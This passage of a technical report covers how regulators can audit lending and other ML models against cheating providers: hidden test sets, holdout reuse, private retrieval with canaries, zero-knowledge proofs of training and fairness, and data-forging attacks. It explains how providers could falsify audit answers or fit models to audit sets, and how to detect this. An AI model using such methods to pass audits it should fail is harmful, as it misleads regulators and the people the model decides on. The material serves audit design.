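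AUDITOPUS also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic and so answers them truthfully. If the provider can recognise the queries, it doesn't need an accomplice, because the honest auditors will count its false answers as genuine.

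## Keeping the audit set secret

A provider can adapt to an audit's inputs only if it knows or recognises them. An auditor can therefore defend against adaptation by keeping the inputs secret, even if it has no private labelled data.

### Fresh inputs and ordinary accounts

The simplest protection is to draw new random applications for every audit, after the lender has finalised its model. The lender can still falsify its answers if it recognises the applications as part of an audit, and each set can be used only once because the lender can store everything it receives.

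If the regulator sends its queries through ordinary accounts, the lender will find it harder to tell them from customers' applications and give them special answers. This works best for services that anyone can use, such as a search engine or a chatbot. A thousand applications to a lender from a handful of new accounts would stand out, and so would pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

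The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets EU regulators obtain product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, in its online edition of the AI Act, every reference to a product in that regulation includes AI systems. For a bank's credit model, the regulator is normally the national financial supervisor. An amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, gives the Commission's AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises, even before it opens an investigation. However, the 2019 regulation was written with physical goods in mind and does not define what counts as a sample of a model that never leaves the provider's servers.

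### Test sets held back from the provider

An auditor can reuse inputs if the provider never sees them. In its face recognition tests, NIST keeps its inputs secret by having developers hand over their software and running it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

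Companies rarely share the weights of valuable language models, so evaluators have to send their questions to the companies' servers. Some providers offer settings that prevent them from logging prompts, but evaluators then have to trust the provider, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, therefore keep two hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a semi-private set for models behind an external interface, which carries a small risk of leakage, and a fully private set for the official competition. For the same reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set of an earlier version, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

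Secure hardware can keep both the questions and the weights private. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues put Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a set of confidential safety prompts into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can attest which program it is running. Each side checks the attestation before sending its data, and only the agreed results come out. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed.

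The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The security argument also assumes that the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer do not collude, and here the cloud operator was Google, whose model was being tested. The evaluators knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

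Secrecy also keeps outsiders from reproducing a result, since they don't have the questions. One compromise is to publish half of the test set, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does. Outsiders can then examine the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half may have trained on the published questions.

### How published scores wear out a hidden set

A hidden test set can lose its value even if no outsider sees a question. The provider learns a little about the set from each published score and can use that when building its next model. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, creating a significant risk that entrants were fitting their programs to those tasks.

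*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with pure noise. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst used 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 as the hidden set. It kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was positive in both sets or negative in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple model. This model scored over 63% on the hidden set because it added up 500 accidental correlations, which averaged only about 0.015 each.

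The damage depends on how much the auditor reveals. Dwork and colleagues proved that after b bits of feedback, the chance that a hidden set is misleading about the next model is at most 2^b times the chance for a fresh set. A pass or fail verdict is one bit. A fresh audit needs 1,476 applicants per group for an error of at most 0.05. The regulator would need 4,248 to keep that guarantee for an eleventh audit after ten verdicts, or nearly 22,700 if it had instead published the measured gap to two decimal places each time. These figures are cautious, and they assume that the lender has learned nothing about the applications except the published results.

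Dwork and colleagues also designed a filter, Thresholdout, that limits the feedback an analyst gets from the hidden set. The analyst submits a figure measured on the training data. If the hidden set gives a similar figure, the analyst receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, the filter reveals the hidden set's figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the filter stops responding. It can safely give a very large number of confirmations because each reveals so little. In the experiment with random labels, the filter prevented the analyst from fitting the hidden set.

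A hidden test set can be reused fewer times when the feedback covers several criteria. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study a ranking that must accurately report the best score so far after k submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of k. When the number of criteria is of order log k and users may weight them as they like, the required size grows with the square root of k. For 10,000 submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

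They also simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of variants and used the feedback to assemble a final entry. This entry came first on the reused test data in 95% of trials when the benchmark revealed results by task, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score. It never came first on held-out data.

Ordinary use seems to do less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, though they leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. A provider determined to pass an audit may behave more like their attacker, but their attacks used at least 2,048 submissions per benchmark. NIST lets a developer submit one algorithm every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune to its test data. At that rate, 2,048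 submissions would take almost 700 years.

*ARC Prize 2024* recommends separate hidden sets for interim and final scores, so that no one gets repeated feedback on the final set. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, keeps 672 questions in reserve to replace its unpublished test set if that set leaks.

### An audit that hides which answers it reads

A regulator often can't obtain the model or pass as a customer, so it has to conduct a declared audit. In 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a way to do this without revealing the audit set. They call it an oblivious audit, because the provider doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor has read.

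The lender and the regulator agree on a large candidate set, for example 10,000 applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the set represents the applicants well. The lender then decides all 10,000 and sends the regulator a digest that commits it to these decisions. The regulator then picks a random sample of, say, 400 applications, retrieves only those decisions, and calculates the gap from them as in any other audit.

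The digest fixes the answers but not the model, so nothing so far shows that the lender's model made those decisions. The lender could still cheat, but it must choose its false answers before it knows which ones the regulator will read.

The retrieval step uses private information retrieval, a protocol for reading an entry in a database without the owner learning which one. Suppose the lender arranges nine decisions in three rows and three columns, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The regulator wants the decision in the top row and middle column. It writes the selection vector (0, 1, 0), which marks the middle column, and encrypts each number separately. The encryption includes randomness, so the lender can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0.

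The encryption scheme also lets the lender calculate with the encrypted numbers. In each row, the lender multiplies every decision by the encrypted number for that column and adds the results. If the top row is 1, 0, 1, the hidden sum is 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, which is the middle decision. The lender performs the same calculation whichever column the regulator chose, and only the regulator can decrypt the result. The calculation involves every entry, so it takes longer for larger databases. Godinot and colleagues use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which does much of the computation in advance and lets the regulator check that the replies come from the decisions fixed by the digest.

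They measured the time and data needed for one retrieval, averaged over ten runs:

| Database size | Time per retrieval | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 1.1 milliseconds | 8.2 KiB |
| 128 MiB | 28 milliseconds | 290 KiB |
| 1 GiB | 117 milliseconds | 855 KiB |
| 8 GiB | 3.6 seconds | 2.4 MiB |

A yes-or-no decision needs only one bit, so even the smallest database could hold about a million decisions. Retrieving 400 would take less than half a second. The times exclude preparation and the work of running the model on the whole candidate set, which is likely to be the larger burden if each decision takes a lot of computation.

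The lender's privacy may be weaker than Godinot and colleagues suggest. They state that the auditor learns only the answers in its audit set. But the lender's reply contains an encrypted number for every row, so a regulator could apparently decrypt the whole column. This would expose more of the lender's decisions without making the audit easier to manipulate.

### Catching false answers with canaries

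When the lender knows the audit set, it can hide an excess with very few false answers. In a balanced audit of 400, two are enough to hide an excess of 0.01. To find these false answers, Godinot and colleagues add canaries, which are audit inputs whose correct answers the auditor already knows from another source, so a single false answer to a canary exposes the manipulation.

Suppose the lender falsifies m of n answers and the regulator has k canaries. Let q be the probability that the lender fails to recognise a canary as one. Each canary then has a probability of qm/n of exposing the lender, and the probability that at least one does so is

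1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With 50 canaries and q at 0.8, the regulator would catch two false answers among 400 about 18% of the time, and ten false answers about 64% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues suggest collecting the known answers from crowdworkers or from the provider's public service. Crowdworkers can give the right answer, but they can't tell the auditor what the provider's model would answer. One model in the experiments, trained on COMPAS, is right only 67% of the time, so it would miss about 16 of 50 canaries based on true labels even if the provider were honest. For a model like this, the canaries have to come from the service that ordinary users see.

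Besides COMPAS, the experiments used a dataset of credit card customers and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. In each case, the provider wanted to pass an audit that allowed at most half its model's true gap. The hidden audits used a random half of the candidate set, and the known audits were the same size. The table gives the calculated results for 50 canaries and q = 0.8.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, known set | False answers, hidden set | Detection, known set | Detection, hidden set |
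|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

On HateDay, the auditor would need about 4,000 canaries to detect the manipulation 90% of the time. This is partly because the original gap was only 0.008, so there was little to hide. The smaller language group also made up just 8% of the posts, so a few false answers were enough to change its rate.

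### How much does hiding the set add?

The hidden-set figures come from the paper's central theorem, which gives a number of false answers sufficient for a provider to pass with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't show that a provider needs that many, so it doesn't establish Godinot and colleagues' claim that their protocol forces a provider to falsify many more answers.

The following calculation is not in their paper. Write g for the true gap, ε for the limit, and s for the smaller group's share, which is the same in the candidate set and the audit set. The share of answers that the provider falsifies is then

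known set: (g − ε) × s

hidden set: (g − ε + margin) × s

The margin protects the provider against an unlucky sample. If the provider reduced the gap in the candidate set exactly to the limit, the regulator's random sample would show a gap above the limit about half the time. Apart from this margin, the two shares are identical. A larger candidate set requires more false answers in total, but the chance of catching one with a canary depends only on the share of answers that are false.

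For COMPAS and race, the gap g is 0.164 and the limit ε is 0.082. The theorem's margin for an 80% chance of passing is 0.113, which is larger than the limit. The provider would need to bring the gap below zero, which is impossible, so Godinot and colleagues have it close the gap completely. The same happens in all seven settings they tested. They therefore compare a provider that hides half its gap with one that hides all of it, which explains why the detection rate often roughly doubles.

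A provider needs a much smaller margin in practice. The theorem relies on Hoeffding's cautious inequality and ignores the fact that the regulator reads half of the candidate set. A normal approximation that allows for this, using the largest possible variance, gives the following figures for COMPAS and race:

| Provider's chance of passing the fairness test | False answers among 2,778 | Detection with 50 canaries |
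|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | 67.9% |
| 80% | 94 | 74.6% |
| 95% | 109 | 79.7% |
| Almost 100% | 156 | 90.0% |

A provider that accepted a 50% chance of failing the fairness test would falsify 2.8% of its answers, the same share as when it knew the audit set, so it would face the same risk from the canaries. To succeed, it must both pass the test and escape the canaries. Its chance of doing so is about 32% with a known set. With a hidden set, its chance is at most about 20%, which requires accepting a small risk of failing the fairness test. Hiding the set therefore helps, but less than the paper's figures suggest, since a provider that closed the whole gap would succeed only 10% of the time.

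The regulator could achieve part of this by demanding all 2,778 answers openly. The provider would again have to falsify 78 of them, but it could then be sure of passing the fairness test. Private retrieval makes passing uncertain again and is meant to let the provider keep most of its decisions confidential. The uncertainty also affects honest providers, because one whose gap is exactly at the limit will fail about half the time.

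### A known candidate set and small groups

Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the provider still knows the candidate set. The provider can falsify answers across the whole set, as in the calculations above. Good results on the set may also mean little if it doesn't represent the people the model serves. If the provider gave the same altered answers to ordinary users who submit an input from the candidate set, the auditor couldn't detect the change using canaries taken from the public service. The auditor can prevent this by recording the canaries' answers before it reveals the candidate set.

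In principle, the auditor could do without a candidate set by sending encrypted inputs for the model to process directly. Godinot and colleagues consider this impractical for now because a neural network would have to perform encrypted calculations at every layer, while their protocol needs one light calculation per answer. Many models would also need changes before they could work on encrypted data.

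Small groups remain a weakness, so Godinot and colleagues recommend a candidate set with enough people from every group and an audit sample without severe imbalance. They also suggest asking for the smaller group's answers first, so that the provider can later falsify answers only for the larger group, where it would need to falsify more of them. A provider that expects the second request could still make all its changes in the first batch.

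Where the auditor places the canaries may matter more. To close a gap of 0.008 within one group, a provider has to falsify about 0.8% of that group's answers, whatever the group's size. If the auditor of HateDay split its 50 canaries equally between the two language groups, the detection formula would give a probability of about 15% instead of 2.8%. But the auditor would then have to find 25 canaries in a group that makes up 8% of the posts.

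## Committing to a model and proving its properties in zero knowledge

Private retrieval makes the lender fix its answers before it learns which ones the regulator will read, but it doesn't show which model produced them. The lender can combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof to show that one hidden set of weights produced the answers, or that those weights have another property the regulator cares about.

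*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts these proofs by what they certify. A proof of training shows that the weights came from a stated procedure and dataset. A proof of testing shows that a reported figure, such as accuracy, is correct for a given model and test set. A proof of inference shows that a single answer came from the committed model. Training is the hardest to prove because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a training run is long, usually involves random choices, and carries its state from one step to the next.

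### How ZkAudit works

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a protocol for providers that want to keep both their weights and their training data secret. A provider could instead hand everything to a third party, but one that both sides trust is hard to find. It could also use multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer network this way could take five petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

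Under ZkAudit, our lender first commits to each training record separately, sorts the commitments into a standard order and publishes them. It then uses a public source of random bits to set the order in which it trains on the records. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of records, so the order affects the result. A trainer who could choose the order could make the model behave differently on particular inputs without anyone noticing.

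The lender starts from random weights or a public model and trains as usual. For each batch, it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old ones. The proof covers the forward pass, which calculates the model's answers; the backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the errors; and the weight update. At the end, the lender publishes all the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

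After the lender publishes its commitment, the regulator sends a function F of the data and the weights. The lender publishes the output of F with a proof that it calculated F correctly. As part of that proof, the lender hashes the weights it used into a short string that would almost certainly differ if any weight did. The regulator checks this string against the commitment, so the lender can't run the audit on a different model.

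If no public source of randomness is available, the lender can derive the training order from a hash of its data commitments. This appears to leave it some control over the order, because a commitment that hides its contents includes a random number. The lender could redo its commitments with new random numbers, get a new order and train again, then repeat this several times and keep the model it liked best. It would have almost no chance of getting one particular order, since even ten records can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

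### From a neural network to constraints

Before a proof system can check a neural network, the prover has to rewrite the network's computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, which means that numbers wrap around to zero when they reach the prime (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*).

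In ZkAudit, the prover arranges these numbers in a grid that must satisfy three kinds of rule. A rule can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy an equation, or the cells in a row to match an entry in a published table. Suppose part of a network multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and 2 and adds the results. The row contains 4, 5, 3, 2 and 22, and the equation requires the last number to equal 4×3 + 5×2. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU isn't a simple equation, the prover shows that the pair (22, 22) appears in a table of correct inputs and outputs.

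Whole numbers can't represent fractions, so the prover multiplies every quantity by a scale factor and rounds it. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and a training step must multiply a gradient of 0.37 by a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient indicates how to change a weight, and the learning rate keeps the change small. In the grid, the two numbers become 370 and 10. Their product, 3,700, includes the scale factor twice, so the prover has to divide it by 1,000 and round the result, 3.7, to a whole number.

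The prover does the division outside the proof and enters the result in the grid. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, it also enters a remainder r and proves that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

In the example, a is 3,700 and c is 1,000, so the left side is 8,400. The correct answer, 4, leaves a remainder of 400, which is within the limit of 2,000. If the lender claimed 3, the remainder would be 2,400, which is too large. If it claimed 5, the remainder would be -1,600, which wraps around to a very large number. A table of permitted remainders rules out both wrong answers. Without the table, the lender could enter any answer and choose a remainder to match.

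The upper limit in Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' constraints also permits a remainder of exactly 2c. If a were 3,500, the lender could round 3.5 either to 4 with a remainder of zero or to 3 with a remainder of 2,000. This does little harm because both answers are equally close. A more serious error in the constraints could let the lender prove something false, since the proof enforces only the constraints as written.

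An earlier system for proving inference discarded the remainder, which would turn 3.7 into 3. For positive numbers, this always errs downwards, so the errors accumulate over many steps, whereas rounding errors tend to cancel out. The difference was large even when no training was involved. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to test three image classifiers from the earlier work. Rounding raised the share of images for which the right label was among the model's top five guesses from 59.1% to 70.4% for the smallest classifier, and from 79.2% to 88.8% for the most accurate.

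Some operations, such as softmax, need more care. Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, divides each of several positive numbers by their total. If the numbers are 0.5 and 1, the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the numbers become 500 and 1,000, and dividing each by their total of 1,500 and rounding gives 0 and 1. ZkAudit multiplies by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. When the researchers removed their version of softmax, the model failed to train.

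### Precision and proving time

A larger scale factor reduces rounding error. If an update should change a weight by 0.0001, a scale factor of 4,096 turns this into 0.41, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. With a scale factor of 32,768, the update becomes 3.28 and rounds to 3.

This precision slows proving because the published tables need an entry for every value a number can take. Doubling the scale factor roughly doubles the size of the tables. The grid must have at least as many rows as the largest table, and proving time grows with the size of the grid. The table below gives the time to prove one training step on a single example, for an image classifier called MobileNet v2 and a small model that recommends films.

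| Scale factor | Image classifier | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | – | 3.2 seconds |
| 4,096 | 47.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 8,192 | 87.8 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 16,384 | 167.0 seconds | 23.8 seconds |
| 32,768 | 328.3 seconds | – |

Verification took about 10 milliseconds for the classifier and 6 for the recommender, whatever the precision. The provider therefore does nearly all the computation, and a regulator could check thousands of these proofs in a minute.

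At the highest precision, training in whole numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues adapted MobileNet to three sets of photographs. Its accuracy was 38.5% on 23 skin diseases, compared with 39.0% in ordinary arithmetic, 79.7% compared with 80.4% on 102 kinds of flower, and 49.8% compared with 50.4% on 196 types of car. The recommender, trained on about 900,000 film ratings, matched the version trained in ordinary arithmetic at a scale factor of 8,192.

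### What the audits cost in 2024

The researchers priced computing time at $1.286 an hour, the rate for a rented cloud machine. They trained the models in full but estimated the cost of proving the whole run. The cheapest proof of training that stayed within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy came to $282. Larger datasets cost much more. The skin collection has 15,557 training images, and at 328 seconds each, a single pass would take about 1,400 machine-hours and cost $1,800. Training normally takes several passes. The provider can reduce this cost somewhat by packing several examples into one grid.

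Once the provider has proved the training, it pays separately for each audit function. One function checked whether a film recommender was suppressing an item. The provider compared the item's score with the scores of a random sample of other items and proved where it ranked. This cost $0.42 with 600 samples, for a margin of 5 percentage points, and $10.59 with 14,979 samples, for a margin of 1 point. These sample sizes come from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, so the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin in either direction.

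Another function compared every image in the flower collection with a copyright holder's work to show that the provider had not trained on anything similar. This cost $108 for 1,020 images and took about five minutes of computing per image. Checking the demographic make-up of a training set would cost the same, but it wouldn't measure how the model treats the people in the data.

To show how the recommender would have behaved with different data or settings, the provider has to train it twice and prove both runs, which cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this is less than 0.1% of what a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison isn't very informative, because their recommender is tiny and a financial audit covers an entire business.

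Other proofs of training have also been limited to fairly small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the earliest practical system in 2023, and it handled logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. Kaizen (2024) handled an image network with ten million parameters but needed nearly 15 minutes for each training iteration. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides proofs of training for XGBoost, a widely used program for building gradient-boosted trees, which suit the tabular data that lenders tend to have.

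### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues designed Confidential-PROFITT (2023), the oldest of the fairness systems considered here, for decision trees and random forests. The provider proves that it built the trees with a particular algorithm that takes fairness into account, without revealing the trees or the data. This proof covers how the lender trained its model, but a regulator usually cares more about how the model treats people.

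*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) identifies a weakness in this approach. A dishonest provider could choose an artificially easy dataset on which the algorithm produces a model that looks fair but treats real customers unfairly. The OATH system accepts any model that produces a score, however the provider trained it, and proves the demographic parity gap directly.

To do this, the provider commits to the model and a dataset, then keeps four hidden counts: the size of each group and the number of positive decisions in each. It proves each decision and each addition, and finally proves that the gap is within the limit. For our lender, the counts are 120 approvals among 200 men and 90 among 200 women. To avoid division, the lender can multiply through by both group sizes, so it must prove that 120×200 − 90×200 = 6,000 is no more than 0.10×200×200 = 4,000. This is false, so no valid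 proof exists. The method requires a proof of inference for every person in the dataset, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a system for neural networks, instead gives each applicant a personal certificate. The certificate includes a distance and guarantees that the decision would stay the same whatever the applicant's sex, and if their other characteristics changed by less than that distance.

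A network with ReLU functions divides the space of possible applicants into regions and is linear within each one. FairProof searches outwards from the applicant's region to the nearest boundary between approval and refusal. It repeats the search for each value of the sensitive attribute and keeps the shortest distance. The proof shows that the search visited real regions of the committed network in the right order. To keep the proof manageable, the provider reports a distance that may be shorter than the true one but never longer.

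The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers with at most ten neurons in total. On a dataset of German loan applicants, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. Franzese and colleagues put the time at about four minutes for a network with 130 parameters. The proof also reveals how many boundaries between regions the search examined, but nothing else about the weights.

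A personal certificate and the demographic parity gap measure different things. A lender that decides only on income could give every applicant an excellent certificate, because changing an applicant's recorded sex would never change the decision. If women in its market earn less than men, the lender could still approve 60% of men and 45% of women.

Two later systems scale to much larger networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces PANDA, which certifies that a decision would survive any small change to the input, the same kind of guarantee that underlies FairProof. PANDA encloses each curved function in the network between two straight lines and calculates how far the output could move, rather than searching through regions. The provider finds suitable lines outside the proof, and the proof has to check each line at only four points. PANDA handled networks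 with 2.9 million parameters in about four to six minutes. On a FairProof network, it took 35 seconds, roughly half as long as FairProof, although FairProof's proofs were smaller and faster to verify.

PANDA can fail to certify a stable decision, so a missing certificate doesn't show that the decision is unstable. Its timings come from versions of the underlying protocols that don't hide the model. Zhong and colleagues expect the versions that do to be slower by a small constant factor.

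*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups' average scores without running the model on anyone. It uses the model's weights and a few facts about the population, such as how much men's and women's average incomes differ and how much individuals vary around those averages. If the groups are alike on average and the weights can't magnify differences very much, their average scores must be similar too. Zhang and colleagues proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The lender can't fit its model to a test set because the limit doesn't use one.

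However, the limit applies to the difference in average scores, which can be much smaller than the difference in approval rates. Suppose every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49. The average scores differ by only 0.02, but a lender that approves everyone above 0.50 approves all the men and none of the women. The two differences are guaranteed to match only if the lender approves each person at random with probability equal to their score. The population figures, particularly if they come from a national census, may also describe the lender's applicants poorly.

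Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They prove only how well the committed model does on text that the auditor chooses and leave out the training run, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. A fairness check would compare the results on two sets of text.

| Work | What the provider proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
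| Yadav and colleagues | One applicant's decision doesn't depend on sex | 130 parameters | about 4 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average scores of two groups differ by at most a stated amount | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues | One decision survives small changes to the input | 2.9 million parameters | about 4 to 6 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | Result on 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

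These times aren't directly comparable because the statements and the hardware differ. The last figure is a sum of separate measurements and estimates for the parts of the calculation, using artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

### What the proofs leave open

All these systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers, which a rival might find useful. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers to disguise the true dimensions, though this would presumably make the proof slower.

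A proof of training also doesn't show whether the training data were any good. If the lender's past decisions favoured men and it trained a model to imitate them, it could honestly prove every step and still end up with a biased model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data manipulated to corrupt the model. An audit function can search the committed data for a known problem, such as a particular copyrighted picture, but only if the auditor has thought to look for it.

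The data used in the audit can be false too. If the regulator asks how a platform's model ranks certain posts, the platform could run the real model on posts it has altered. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore recommend combining ZkAudit with separate proofs that the provider retrieved the right records and prepared them correctly.

The provider also has to agree to each audit function. It would have good reason to refuse some of them, because a zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the function's output. A function that returned the model's first weight would be valid, and enough functions like it would reveal the whole model. Someone has to decide which functions to allow, since the cryptography can't determine which are legitimate.

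The model in the proof can differ from the model in use even when the provider is honest. ZkAudit trains its model in whole numbers, but PANDA and zkLLMPoT work on a rounded copy of an ordinary model. Zhong and colleagues found that rounding usually changed PANDA's calculated limits by less than 1%, but the change reached 6.3% for one of the large networks and 12.6% for the small FairProof network, which they rounded more coarsely. They have no mathematical guarantee that a certificate for the copy also holds for the original.

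A simpler option for a dishonest provider is to fit its model to the test data before committing to the model, which is why Liang and colleagues have the auditor choose the test text only after the commitment. Another is to serve customers with different weights, which works unless the provider also proves that individual answers came from the committed model.

### Cryptographic assumptions

The proofs are sound only against a provider with limited computing power. A provider that could solve certain mathematical problems, which experts believe are infeasible to solve, could produce convincing proofs of false statements.

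ZkAudit needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Otherwise the lender could prepare two sets of weights that match the same commitment. In the original form of zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor sends the prover unpredictable challenges. In most practical systems, the prover instead calculates the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, so that anyone can check the proof later without taking part. As Scaramuzza and colleagues explain, the security argument for this shortcut usually treats the hash function as if it were perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

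Many of the systems also assume that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. In a suitable mathematical group, combining an element with itself x times is easy, but recovering x from the result appears infeasible. Liang and colleagues include this assumption in their soundness theorem because a provider that could compute discrete logarithms could open its commitment to different weights.

ZkAudit also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but less directly. Its proofs use public parameters derived from a secret number that nobody is supposed to know. More than 75 participants generated these parameters together, and the secret is safe if at least one of them was honest and destroyed their part. But anyone who could compute discrete logarithms in the group used for the parameters could recover the secret and forge proofs. ZkAudit can also use a method that needs no secret,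 but this method produces larger proofs and relies on the same assumption.

The number of proofs weakens the guarantee slightly, because one forged step can corrupt the whole chain. A run with a million training steps needs up to about five million hashes, commitments and proofs. If the chance of forging each one is 2^-128, the chance of forging at least one is still below one in 10^31. An error in the constraints or the software is far more likely.

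On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so nobody outside the group they have informed can yet tell whether the weaknesses affect these proofs. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to replace methods based on discrete logarithms and on factoring large numbers. The announcement is therefore consistent with a weakness in discrete logarithms, but also with a weakness in factoring alone, which would not affect the proofs described here.

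If the weakness did concern discrete logarithms in the groups these systems use, and were practical to exploit, a provider that knew about it could prove false statements about its model. Proofs made before the announcement wouldn't necessarily be safe. The companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed, and they haven't revealed when they found them.

Adopting the NIST standards wouldn't fix the proofs, because those standards cover encryption and digital signatures. Providers would need a different proof system, such as one that relies only on hash functions. Scaramuzza and colleagues list resistance to quantum computers among the five properties a proof system for machine learning should have. A provider that had committed to its weights with an ordinary hash, as ZkAudit allows, could keep that commitment and redo the proofs in the new system.

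## Why the model must be fixed before the test data are drawn

A provider that knows the audit set can fit its model to that set before committing to the model, and so mislead the auditor even if the cryptography is flawless. Luck and colleagues presented this problem and a remedy at USENIX Security in 2026, following a workshop paper, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*.

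### An insurer that knows the test cases

Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants at least 95% of the decisions to be correct, but the insurer saves money by denying claims. After the auditor sends an audit set, the insurer puts together training data fitted to that set, trains a model on them and commits to the model. It then proves that the committed model is at least 95% accurate on the audit set, and can later prove to each customer that the decision came from that model. Both proofs are valid, but the model may still wrongly deny most of the claims outside the audit set.

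An additional proof of training wouldn't expose the insurer, because the insurer followed its declared training procedure correctly. The problem is in the training data, which the insurer chose. In ordinary data poisoning, an outsider inserts harmful records into the training data of a provider that wants an accurate model and can inspect its own data for damage. Here the provider is the attacker, and the auditor can see neither the data nor the model.

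Luck and colleagues distinguish two properties. The tested property, f, is that the model meets the standard on the audit set. The true property, F, is that it meets the standard on the whole population the auditor drew the set from. The proof establishes f, but the auditor wants to know whether F holds.

### Results for decision trees and neural networks

The researchers tried the manipulation on six public datasets of tabular records, including COMPAS, German Credit and ACSEmployment. The audit set had 1,000 records (500 for German Credit), and a separate 30% of each dataset served as fresh data. They mainly used decision trees and averaged the results over ten runs. The most extreme case produced the figures given earlier, over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh data. On the three datasets they used to test fairness, the demographic parity gap between men and women was close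 to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on fresh data.

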